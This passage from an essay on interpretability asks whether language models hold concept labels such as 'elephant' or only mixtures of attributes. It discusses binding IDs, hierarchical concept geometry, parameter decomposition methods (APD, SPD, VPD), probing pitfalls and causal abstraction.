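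Feng and Steinhardt tested this by exchanging the tags without changing the names or countries. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples, then added or subtracted it inside LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less when they exchanged only the countries' tags, and to 1% or less with only the names' tags, because the model paired each person with the wrong country. Exchanging both sets of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, since the two exchanges cancel out as the formula predicts.

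Tags from one task also work in another. In passages with three pairs, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, the capitals task's own tags gave 88%, tags from a task about fruits gave 80%, and tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%. Tags from a task with longer biographical descriptions gave only 47%.

Binding IDs are not label components in chanind's sense. The first pair gets the same tag whether it is about Alice, an elephant or a green square, so the tag carries no information about what kind of thing it marks. But binding IDs show that a language model doesn't have to fit an elephant and all its odd attributes into one activation vector. The words "elephant" and "pink" have activations at different places in the text, and matching tags can connect them. A model may therefore handle chanind's test case easily even if no single vector passes it. Feng and Steinhardt did not break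 f_E(elephant) down into attributes, so their experiment doesn't settle whether it contains a label.

Models also use mechanisms other than these tags. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound the attribute directly to the entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, argues that models don't rely only on an item's position among the others to find it. Position works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the models also use a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it goes with, and a reflexive one, which points to the item directly. The lexical mechanism comes closer to what chanind wanted, because it depends on the particular word, not just its place in a list.

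### What remains of an elephant without the mammal

Researchers can also look for a label in nested categories. An elephant is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so a researcher can subtract the broader category from the narrower one and examine what is left. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this for the last layer of a language model, where the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its activation vector with that token's vector, called the unembedding vector.

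Their definition of a concept's direction is close to a formal version of chanind's demand. Moving an activation along the animal direction must make words for animals more likely, without changing the relative odds of words for mammals and words for birds or affecting anything that can vary independently of being an animal. By this standard, the elephant direction in the thousand-animal model doesn't represent "elephant", because moving along it also makes words for other big, grey things more likely.

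The definition implies that every word for an animal has the same dot product with the animal direction, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". In slides on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) describe a further consequence, that subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves a vector at right angles to "animal". If "animal" were (2, 0) and "mammal" were (2, 3), that vector would be (0, 3). Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and reported that their geometry in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 model families matched the theory.

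Even a perfect match would not show that a concept has a label component. Subtracting "mammal" from "elephant" removes what elephants share with other mammals, but what remains could still be a trunk, great size and grey skin.

The right angles may also mean very little. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues traced them to a step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors spread equally in all directions. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can put all the tokens at right angles to one another, and the predicted geometry then holds for any categories.

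They showed this with made-up categories for the first six letters of the alphabet. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", d, e and f are "rubes", and a alone is a "lant". If the six letter vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Subtracting the blegg vector from the lant vector leaves (2a − b − c)/3, whose dot product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0, so the nonsense hierarchy passes the test.

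Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the result is only approximate, but random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02 (1/√2048). Golechha and colleagues found the same pattern with random categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and with untrained unembedding vectors. Words for joy were also at right angles to "sadness", although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. These controls make the right angles much weaker evidence that a model has organised its concepts into a hierarchy.

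The vectors nevertheless have some real hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) started from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their fitted formula, each extra step between two words in the hierarchy cuts the strength of this association to about 29% of its previous value. From this pattern alone, they predicted that the main directions of variation would first separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than a shuffled control did, with or without whitening.

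Vectors built purely from the co-occurrence formula also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles. As a control, Nava and Wyart paired categories with the wrong parents, which gave clearly different angles. This control does not answer the criticism about whitening, because the made-up letters pass it too. Subtracting "rube" from "lant" leaves a remainder whose cosine with "rube" is −0.5 instead of 0. The comparison detects only that the narrower category's words belong to the broader one.

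In the co-occurrence account, the finest directions separate closely related concepts, such as daisies and poppies, so ordinary word statistics can give a single word a component that its broader categories don't supply. A researcher looking for a label might find such a component for "elephant", but that would not show that any circuit used it.

Park and colleagues' method also covers only the last layer and concepts that fit into a single token, so it can't handle the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, for example. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) points out these limits and extends the search for hierarchies to the intermediate layers, where circuits that hold facts about elephants would do much of their processing. A direct test for a label would subtract from "elephant" everything that the model's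 attributes can supply in those layers, swap the remainder with the one for "rabbit", and check whether the model's answers about the two animals are swapped too.

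## The view that a concept is whatever the model's circuits read

In Bushnaq's view, a model has a concept if some of its circuits take the corresponding variable as input. When a circuit looks up facts by projecting the activation vector onto the elephant direction, "elephant" is one of the variables the model works with, even though the direction is a mixture of size, furriness and forty-eight other attributes. Subtracting from "elephant" everything that attributes can supply is a sensible test only if a concept must have something left over, which Bushnaq denied.

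Part of his case answered the claim that attributes are the model's "base units". Every feature direction in a network, including size and furriness, is also a weighted sum of individual neurons. If being a mixture ruled out "elephant", it would also rule out "size" and leave only neurons, a result almost nobody wants. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that its units each combine unrelated functions.

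The argument works against the claim that a mixture can't be a concept. It is weaker against chanind, who preferred attributes because they vary freely and the animals in the model don't. He can treat attributes as basic without treating neurons as basic. Bushnaq therefore needs a positive reason to count the elephant as a concept, and his reason is that the model's circuits read it.

### Why the giraffe fails and the elephant passes

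Bushnaq denied that the later layers of the drawing model think "giraffe", yet he counted "elephant" as a feature of the thousand-animal model. Both models store an animal as fifty attribute settings, but they differ by his standard because only the thousand-animal model has circuits that read the whole mixture of attributes that makes up an animal.

Suppose the drawing model's later layers learned to put an acacia tree behind every giraffe, using a circuit that projects the fifty settings onto the giraffe mixture and draws a tree when the result is high. By Bushnaq's standard, these layers would now have a giraffe feature, although the fifty settings for a giraffe would be the same as before. An SAE trained on those settings would return the same dictionary for both versions of the model, so it couldn't show which one has the feature.

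The standard also makes concepts local to particular layers. A model could have a notion of a giraffe at some layers but not others, so the question of whether "the model" has one may have no single answer.

### The shortest description

A commenter in the same thread suggested giving each input its shortest description. If animals were the only units, the description of the especially cute rabbit would need some dolphin for the extra cuteness, and small amounts of many other animals to correct for the dolphin. "Rabbit" plus a little "cute" is shorter than either that or a full list of attributes. Animals and attributes would both count as units because both shorten descriptions, and they would not have to form one dictionary.

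The commenter left open how to find these units. The proposal also doesn't define length, which matters. Suppose each attribute setting takes 4 bits, and describing an animal by its attributes takes 200 bits. Picking one animal out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, which saves 190. But the dictionary also has to define "elephant", which takes another 200 bits, so the entry only shortens the total description once an elephant appears a second time.

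By this count, almost any mixture that recurs deserves a name, including the giraffe in the original drawing layers, even though no circuit reads it. If the dictionary itself adds nothing to the count, every input deserves a name. The proposal also needs a standard for how accurate the description must be and a definition of which texts it has to cover.

The giraffe is included because the rule shortens a description of the activations, whereas Bushnaq's standard concerns what the model does with them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) distinguish these aims in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. SAEs are used to find short descriptions of activations, and the paper's own method to find short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation. They call the weights "merely a proxy measure" for this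 and say they have no principled way to measure how simple a part of a network's computation is.

### Taking the weights apart

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike activations, they don't change with the input. Bushnaq proposed first splitting the weights into simple circuits, then looking at the directions those circuits read and write. He expected this to reveal both the animals and the attributes in his thousand-animal model.

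Braun and colleagues also start from the mechanism, meaning a part of the weights that does one job. They suggest that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Someone can define "cat or car", but it is a feature only if the network has machinery that handles cats and cars together.

They apply the same reasoning to an SAE entry for Einstein, which earlier work had found to point in a similar direction to entries for physics, Germany and famous people. They attribute the similarity to the network applying its physics mechanisms to Einstein, which requires his direction to contain something those mechanisms can read. The elephant direction in Bushnaq's model overlaps with the size direction for the same reason.

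The two-number picture shows why weights avoid the double counting that defeated the single dictionary. An elephant is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is size and the second is greyness. Suppose one weight matrix W supplies the "Africa" circuit, the door circuit and a third circuit that uses greyness to judge camouflage. Then

W = a (0.8, 0.6) + d (1, 0) + c (0, 1)

where a, d and c are the directions that carry the results to the three circuits. Each term is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It reads one number by projecting the activation vector onto one direction, and it writes that number along another.

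For an elephant, the three terms are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the same values the circuits use. The parts must add up to the weights, not the activation vector, so nothing is counted twice.

Interventions also become more selective. Deleting the elephant direction from the activation vector erased the elephant's size too, whereas deleting the first term of W reduces the Africa circuit's input to 0 but leaves the door circuit's input at 0.8.

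In a trained network nobody knows the terms in advance, so a method has to find them. Braun and colleagues called theirs attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. ("Attribution" here means credit for an output and has nothing to do with attributes such as size.) APD trains a set of parts to meet three demands:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. As few parts as possible are needed for any one input. The method estimates how much each part contributed to the output, runs the network with only the top scorers, and adjusts those parts until the output matches the original.
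3. Each part is simple, meaning that it spans few directions and few layers.

APD took a lot of compute because every part could be as large as the whole network. The researcher also had to choose in advance how many parts should be active, and a poor choice spoiled the result.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed both problems. Its method, SPD, uses only rank-one parts. Small trained networks predict how necessary each part is for the current input, giving it a score from 0 to 1. SPD then shrinks the less necessary parts by random amounts and trains both the parts and the networks to keep the output the same. A penalty pushes the scores towards zero, so a part keeps a high score only if removing it would change the output. Rank-one parts that always work together still have to be grouped into larger ones, which was easy in the toy models because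 the researchers knew what the groups should be.

### What the toy models recovered

The first test used the small network that represents five features with two numbers. A correct decomposition has one part per feature. APD's parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too small. SPD's parts had a similarity of 1.000 and were within about 1% of the right size. Both methods also worked on a version with forty features in ten dimensions.

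The SPD paper then inserted into the middle of this network a matrix that copies the two numbers unchanged. SPD found five parts for the first matrix and two for the copying matrix, while APD failed. This is the closest any of these toy models comes to the elephant, because one matrix treats the space as five sparse features and the next treats it as two dense numbers. But because the copying matrix only passes the two numbers on, any two independent directions would describe it equally well, so neither direction corresponds to an attribute such as size.

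In a harder case, a network had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. Braun and colleagues checked APD's parts by deleting half of them at random. The output barely changed if the relevant part survived, but got much worse if it was deleted. However, some parts also carried a piece of a second function.

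The two methods gave different results for the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD split it into 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 parts that were nearly always active together and so amounted to a single block. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say they had been unsure beforehand which result was right. They concluded that APD's was wrong, partly because SPD reproduced the original computation more cleanly.

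When the same functions were spread over two layers, APD still found parts that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions. SPD handled two and three layers. In the two-layer case, its parts slightly overstated the neurons' contributions, and the researchers didn't know why.

None of these toy models has both animal circuits and attribute circuits. They show that the methods can find circuits, including ones that share neurons, but do not test Bushnaq's prediction about his own example.

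### Results on language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer model trained on an artificial copying task and to GPT-2 small. For GPT-2 small, it used just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. The paper warns that when the data use only a small part of a model, training can write new computation into the unused parts, which may produce a tidy circuit that the original model never had. Decomposing a model using only sentences about elephants would carry the same risk.

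The 2026 work by Bushnaq and colleagues covered a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD. The adversary searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal does the most damage.

The VPD paper uses an absurd decomposition to explain why the check must be so strict. For every text, one could invent a set of weights that gives the right output on that text, and call it a part. Each input would then need only one part, but the parts would amount to a lookup table, from which we would learn nothing about the model. VPD rules this out by requiring the output to stay right when any combination of the unnecessary parts is left in or taken out. The invented parts would fail because leaving in a few extra ones would ruin the output.

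VPD found about 10,000 working parts, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position in a text. Some of these parts read overlapping variables. In one attention matrix (attention moves information between words), one part responds to "it" and another responds to words that often come before "is", such as "there" and "it". The two overlap roughly as "elephant" and "mammal" do, but the elephant case would also require the narrower direction to be a sum of directions that other circuits read.

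VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts even as the number available varied eightfold. The comparison methods, which learn dictionaries for predicting a layer's output, used more entries whenever more were available. VPD's stable count is good evidence that the number of parts is not just a product of how many the researcher allows. The researchers also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing what a single part writes, which suggests that the descriptions of at least some parts are accurate.

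The decomposition also loses a lot. With only the parts it classed as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Some of the parts it classed as unnecessary clearly mattered too, because the adversary could do worse damage by choosing which of them to remove. The model's predictions then differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 search steps, and by 40 after 320.

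*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trained parameter decompositions on three larger models, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, with up to 36,864 parts. But we don't know the correct parts of any language model in advance, so using larger models won't by itself show whether a decomposition has found them. A small hand-built model with twenty animals and five attributes would be a better test of Bushnaq's prediction.

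### When both kinds of circuit share a matrix

There is some reason to doubt that such a test would come out as he expected. The matrix W above also splits by attribute:

W = (0.8a + d) (1, 0) + (0.6a + c) (0, 1)

The first part reads size and sends it to the Africa and door circuits. The second reads greyness and sends it to the Africa and camouflage circuits. Each part has rank one, and the two add up to W exactly, as the earlier three do. For an elephant, this split needs two parts, while the split by circuit needs three. A method designed to use few parts will therefore select this split, and "elephant" will not be among the directions it finds.

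In the full model, the outcome depends on how many attribute circuits matter at once. Suppose all the circuits read through one matrix. Splitting it by attribute gives fifty parts, and an elephant needs all of them because the elephant reading depends on every attribute. Splitting it by circuit gives 1,050 parts, and an elephant needs its own part plus one for each attribute that affects the output. If five attributes matter, the split by circuit needs only six parts. If all fifty matter, it needs 51, one more than the split by attribute, even though the elephant circuit is the same.

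Bushnaq's prediction is much more likely to hold if the animal circuits have their own matrix. An elephant then needs one part if the matrix is split by animal, and fifty if it is split by attribute. If the animal circuits share a matrix with other circuits, the answer depends on how simplicity is measured. A part that sends size to hundreds of circuits is arguably less simple than one that sends "elephant" to a single circuit, but both have rank one, so a measure based on rank scores them the same.

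SPD is similarly sensitive in practice. In the network with 100 functions, its description of the outgoing matrix depended on how heavily it penalized necessary parts. With a moderate penalty it found 50 parts acting as one block, while a high penalty produced roughly one part per function but made the output less accurate. That loss of accuracy is a reason to prefer the moderate penalty, but accuracy is less useful for choosing a setting in a language model, where every setting so far loses some.

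### How many circuits are enough?

Bushnaq's standard requires "some" circuits, and one appears to be enough. A model that has learned a single fact about capybaras would then have the concept of a capybara. This is lenient, but any higher number would be arbitrary. The standard also allows odd concepts. A model with a circuit for words that begin with "ca" might well have a "cat or car" feature, and Braun and colleagues would accept that as a concept if the circuitry were really there.

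It is harder to decide when two circuits read the same variable. Suppose the Africa circuit reads the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a diet circuit reads (0.6, 0.8), and both ignore readings below 0.3. The Africa circuit gets 1 for an elephant, 0.28 for the polar bear at (0.8, −0.6) and 0 for the mouse at (−0.6, 0.8). The diet circuit gets 0.96, 0 and 0.28 for the same animals. Both circuits respond only to the elephant, so the model answers both questions correctly, but they read different directions. One can say that the model has two elephant concepts, one blurred concept or none, and the standard sets no threshold for how similar the directions must be.

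The standard also needs a definition of "circuit" that doesn't depend on the tool. Every row of every weight matrix reads some direction, and with enough rows, one may lie close to the "giraffe" direction by chance, even in the original drawing layers. If such a match counted as a circuit, the standard would no longer distinguish the two imagined models.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues caution that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy models. They also say that requiring complete resistance to the adversary would be too strict, since the adversary can add up harmless noise in unused circuits until the output changes. They suggest asking which removals a researcher might realistically want to make. That is sensible for editing a model, but it makes the boundary of a circuit depend partly on what the researcher plans to do.

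Deleting weights is a more independent check. In the thousand-animal model, a researcher can remove one rank-one piece of the weights so that the model loses a fact about elephants but gives the same answers to everything else, because the filter was already discarding the other animals' readings. The original drawing layers have no such piece for the giraffe, because they have no filter on the giraffe mixture. Removing anything that reads the mixture would also distort the horse, the camel and every other animal whose settings overlap with the giraffe's.

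This difference exists whether or not a decomposition method finds it. Even when all fifty attributes matter and the shorter split leaves the elephant out, one can still remove the elephant piece by itself. But deletion alone doesn't rule out "cat or car", since removing the cat and car pieces together affects only cats and cars. Ruling it out also requires the claim that two simple pieces are a better description than one combined piece.

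## General criteria for representation, applied to the elephant

Deleting some of a model's weights can show that it handles elephants separately, but not whether separate handling amounts to having a notion of them. Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued over a similar question, which is when a brain state represents something rather than merely varying with it. Several recent accounts extend their answers to neural networks. None discusses the elephant, so they offer a fairly neutral way to judge between chanind and Bushnaq.

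### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. Harding motivates them with a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might say that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we first need to know what it means for a model to take a word for a verb.

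The criteria apply to a system S that performs a task D, which is a finite set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The lower layers turn an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the upper layers turn that vector into an output. The property Z is a set of labels, here "elephant" and "not elephant", and each input has a true label. Running the whole task produces a pattern of activations,

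h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}

which represents Z if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
2. Use: S uses this information to perform D.
3. Misrepresentation: h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input s in D.

A vector misrepresents an input if it leads the upper layers to treat the input as having a label it doesn't have. This can happen because the lower layers malfunctioned or because the inputs have changed since training. Harding included this criterion because researchers want representations to explain a model's errors as well as its successes.

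Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, but accepts that researchers could treat them as a rough definition in many experiments. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt them for neural networks in general.

### How little information proves

Both imagined models easily meet the Information criterion, because the fifty settings identify the animal. But greyness alone carries some information about elephants, because an animal is more likely to be an elephant if it is grey. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same sense. If any amount of information were enough for representation, greyness would represent elephants. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can carry a lot of information about a variable without having any state that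 represents it.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, breaks the step from information to use into smaller ones. A state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, later stages may be able to read its format easily, and the system may actually use it. A state can meet some of these conditions and not others. The signal leaving the retina contains the information needed to identify an object, but in a format that needs much more processing. A rat's brain might hold information about the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format, although the texture doesn't help the rat find food.

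Baker and colleagues sort research into three levels, according to whether it treats representations as information, as something usable, or as something the system uses. The giraffe in the drawing model's later layers reaches the second level but not the third, because one projection can recover it from the fifty settings but no circuit does. The elephant in the thousand-animal model reaches the third level.

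They think each level suits different research, so they don't consider the third more correct than the others. A machine-learning researcher who wants to compare two ways of encoding images may need only the first level. But they grant that information alone can't explain errors. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right, although their visual system carries as much information about its position as anyone else's.

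### When the probe does the work

Information is also hard to attribute to the model if the probe is powerful. The words of a prompt contain everything needed to tell whether it is about an elephant, so a probe as capable as a language model could find elephants in the raw text before the network had processed it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt, in which one person may be able to follow clues that another can't. He therefore recommends small probes, preferably linear ones.

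A second safeguard is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 and in which the researcher also trains the probe on arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorising. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the thousand animals and train a probe to predict the results. A linear probe on fifty numbers can usually fit arbitrary labels for up to about a hundred animals. With a thousand, it would get only somewhat more than half right. A large non-linear probe could learn the whole list, so its success on a real property such as "mammal" would be weak evidence about the model.

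Control tasks detect when a probe has memorised, but a probe can also calculate the property itself. To try to rule this out, one experimenter chose a property too complicated for a linear probe to calculate, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100,000 requests to explain a topic, each preceded by invented details about the user. When the details satisfied a decision tree with seven kinds of condition, such as gender, employment and age, the explanation had to include a word like "surprising".

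Before this training, a linear probe could predict whether the details satisfied the tree with at most 74% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probe could read individual details, such as gender, but it computes only a weighted sum, which can't evaluate a whole tree. After training, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time, and from layer 13 the probe was 100% accurate. The 26-point increase is good evidence that the model had learned to do most of the calculation itself.

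The experimenter then trained the model to give ordinary explanations regardless of the details. The "surprising" answers disappeared almost completely, but the probe's accuracy stayed at around 90% and was still about 85% after 10,000 further examples. By Harding's criteria, the model had stopped using the information for this task but kept much of it. The experimenter didn't know how much of the tree the model would still have to evaluate for the probe to reach 90%, and the results of a few branches might be enough.

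This method works best when the property is hard to compute. If a linear probe can recover facts about the prime factors of a huge number, the model must have done nearly all the factoring. "Elephant" is very easy to compute, since a single weighted sum of the fifty settings gives the answer. In the thousand-animal model, a fact circuit computes that sum and a probe repeats it, but in the drawing model's later layers, only the probe computes it. Using a weaker probe can't distinguish the two cases, because even the weakest useful probe can compute a weighted sum.

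### When a probe looks for the wrong variable

A successful probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property. Yetman discusses a study by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using activations from a LLaMA model. The probes reached between 72% and 97% accuracy, but some did worse than chance on negated statements. An elephant probe that actually detects trunks would fail similarly on an elephant without one.

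The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the model lacks the concept. Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues built in 2023, shows how this can happen. They trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. According to Yetman, up to 99.99% of its moves were legal. A version whose training data left out a quarter of the game tree still made 99.98% legal moves on ordinary games, so it can't just have been repeating memorised sequences.

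Researchers first tested whether probes could recover from the model which squares held black discs and which held white ones. Linear probes did badly and non-linear probes did well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites this work as a demonstration of a non-linear representation, but also points to a later study by Nanda and colleagues. In that study, a linear probe worked well at identifying whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

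The reason is simple arithmetic. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then

c = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form pm + qt + r. The disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, so both of these scores should be positive, and they add up to 2r. The disc is white when m and t have opposite signs, so those two scores should be negative, but they also add up to 2r. No choice of p, q and r can satisfy both conditions.

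The model had a linear variable for the information, but the researchers had labelled the discs black or white, as a spectator would. A non-linear probe could compute the colour on its own by multiplying m by t, so its success doesn't show that the model ever computes "black" or "white".

A search for elephants could fail in the same way. In stories about an elephant and a lion, a model might store whether each animal is the hunter and, separately, which species is hunting. The species of each animal would follow from these two variables, but no linear probe could read it from them.

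Yetman concludes that a probe's success is good evidence that the information is present, and that its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. He thinks the failure of every reasonable probe would be strong, though not conclusive, evidence of absence. But linear Othello probes that tested for black and white would have kept failing, whatever their size or training data.

### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

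Yetman proposes that a state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He considers these four conditions jointly sufficient but doesn't claim that all of them are necessary. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances, including changes that never actually occur.

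The last condition limits how many things count as represented. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver doesn't use that information, so for the driver the map represents the streets and not the ink.

In Harding's account, activations represent a property relative to one task. Yetman objects that this is too narrow, since a map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from the station to one shopping centre. A model that has learned only where elephants live meets Harding's criteria for questions about habitat, but it is much less obvious that it has robust elephant-related behaviour.

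Yetman also leaves out misrepresentation. Harding wants it to explain failure, but Yetman argues that neither a correct nor an incorrect representation explains anything by itself. For example, a driver with a perfect map will reliably get lost if they hold the compass the wrong way round, and a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every street except the highways.

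These examples count against explaining every failure by a misrepresentation. They are weaker reasons to drop the criterion, which only requires that an error be possible. The highway map meets the criterion because it misrepresents the other streets. Yetman's better objection is that knowledge is a representational state and can't be false. Harding could answer that the state inside the system could have existed without being knowledge.

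The thousand-animal model can misrepresent its input. Given text about the trunk of a grey car, the lower layers might produce the elephant's settings, and the fact circuit would then make "Africa" more likely. But this vector would also be wrong about ears, skin and diet. It is less clear whether the model can be wrong about "elephant" while being right about all fifty attributes.

The elephant that a witch has given a rabbit's body appears to be such a case. The settings describe the body correctly and the elephant reading is close to zero, yet the animal is an elephant. The vector misrepresents Z if Z is the species, but is correct if Z is "has the usual attributes of an elephant". Every elephant in the training data has both properties, so the model's success on that data doesn't favour either one.

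Harding's framework tests a claim that a researcher has already made about a given property Z, so it can't be used to determine which of two properties is the right one when they always occur together. By demanding a label, chanind in effect requires a variable for the species. Bushnaq's model represents something that works as well as that variable on every text it was trained on.

### Using "giraffe" or using its attributes

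The Use criterion seems to separate the two models, but deleting a direction is too crude a test of it. The drawing model's later layers use only attributes, yet deleting the giraffe direction would still ruin its picture of a giraffe, because the deletion also removes the attributes.

To test use, Harding proposes an intervention that leaves the activation vector otherwise unchanged. No intervention can fully do this when a direction consists entirely of attributes, but it can leave a few of them intact. Suppose all fifty attributes contribute equally to the elephant direction. If a researcher sets forty-nine of them to zero and leaves size alone, the elephant reading falls from 1 to 0.02, while the door circuit still receives the correct size.

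Changing the attributes gradually gives a cleaner test. Setting one attribute of an ordinary elephant to zero lowers its reading from 1 to 0.98, and a circuit that subtracts 0.5 still recalls "Africa". Setting twenty-five to zero lowers the reading to 0.5, and the circuit no longer recalls it. Recall depends on the total, and no single attribute is essential. In the drawing model, each setting changes one thing about the picture, such as the tail, and nothing depends on how close the whole set comes to a giraffe.

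Yetman's conditions separate the models less clearly. The later layers draw giraffes robustly, and the fifty numbers cause this. If drawing giraffes counts as giraffe-related behaviour, the fifty numbers together represent a giraffe. To rule this out, one would have to add that the behaviour must depend on the information *as* information about giraffes, which is close to what Bushnaq's standard already requires.

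### Matching the network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues define precisely what it means to play a causal role by comparing the network with a simpler algorithm. In their example, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task has a variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a final step that compares the two variables.

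To test whether a network works this way, a researcher can swap the part of the activations that supposedly holds "the second pair matches" between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In general, the network L implements the algorithm H if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted change i to the network. Here ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. A variable that plays the right part in this scheme represents whatever that part requires, such as "the second pair matches". Earlier experiments found the algorithm in a trained network, but only after rotating the activation space, because no group of individual neurons held either variable.

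In the two-number picture, suppose we replace the mouse's elephant reading of 0 with an elephant's reading of 1. The mouse's vector changes from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0.2, 1.4), and the circuit now recalls "Africa", as an algorithm with an elephant variable predicts. The mouse's size reading also changes, from −0.6 to 0.2. This doesn't count against an algorithm that only answers questions about where animals live, because it has no size variable.

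An algorithm that also judges what fits through a door needs both the elephant variable and the size variable, and the researcher must be able to change either without changing the other. We could set the elephant variable to 0 for an elephant and keep its size at 0.8, but its greyness would then have to fall to −1.07, which would give the camouflage circuit a wrong input. In fifty dimensions, only fifty linear variables can be set independently, far fewer than 1,050. Causal abstraction therefore has the same limit that Bushnaq found for dictionaries. The model implements one algorithm with animals as variables and another with attributes, but no linear map of the shared vector gives an algorithm with all of them as separate variables.

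Comparing the intermediate values directly doesn't settle the matter either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the model's. The sum over animals and the sum over attributes both match the vector exactly.

In the drawing model, copying only the giraffe reading into a run about a horse produces a mixture of the two animals, while copying all fifty numbers produces a proper giraffe. An algorithm with a single variable for "which animal?" therefore passes every swap between ordinary animals, as long as that variable can take up all fifty numbers. The unicorn counts against this algorithm, because only an algorithm with attributes can predict its picture.

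### Maps flexible enough to find anything

An apparent match between a network and an algorithm can also come from the translation between them rather than from the network itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation may be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network implements every algorithm for the task it solves. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations, every layer can reach every possible output, the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, and the network solves the task.

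If every input leaves a unique trace, a sufficiently complicated translation can act as a strong probe that can also set activations. It can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and choose activations that make the network give the required output.

Sutter and colleagues measured how often such a swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts. On the task with two pairs, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in its earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables are mainly in the earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. In an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached more than 80%. But these maps stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that stores the first object unchanged, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

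They then tested language models from the Pythia family, which had to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a flexible map could also match the algorithm to the models with 31 million and 70 million. For untrained models of every size, the match was perfect. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases, and the problem is wider in practice than the proof suggests.

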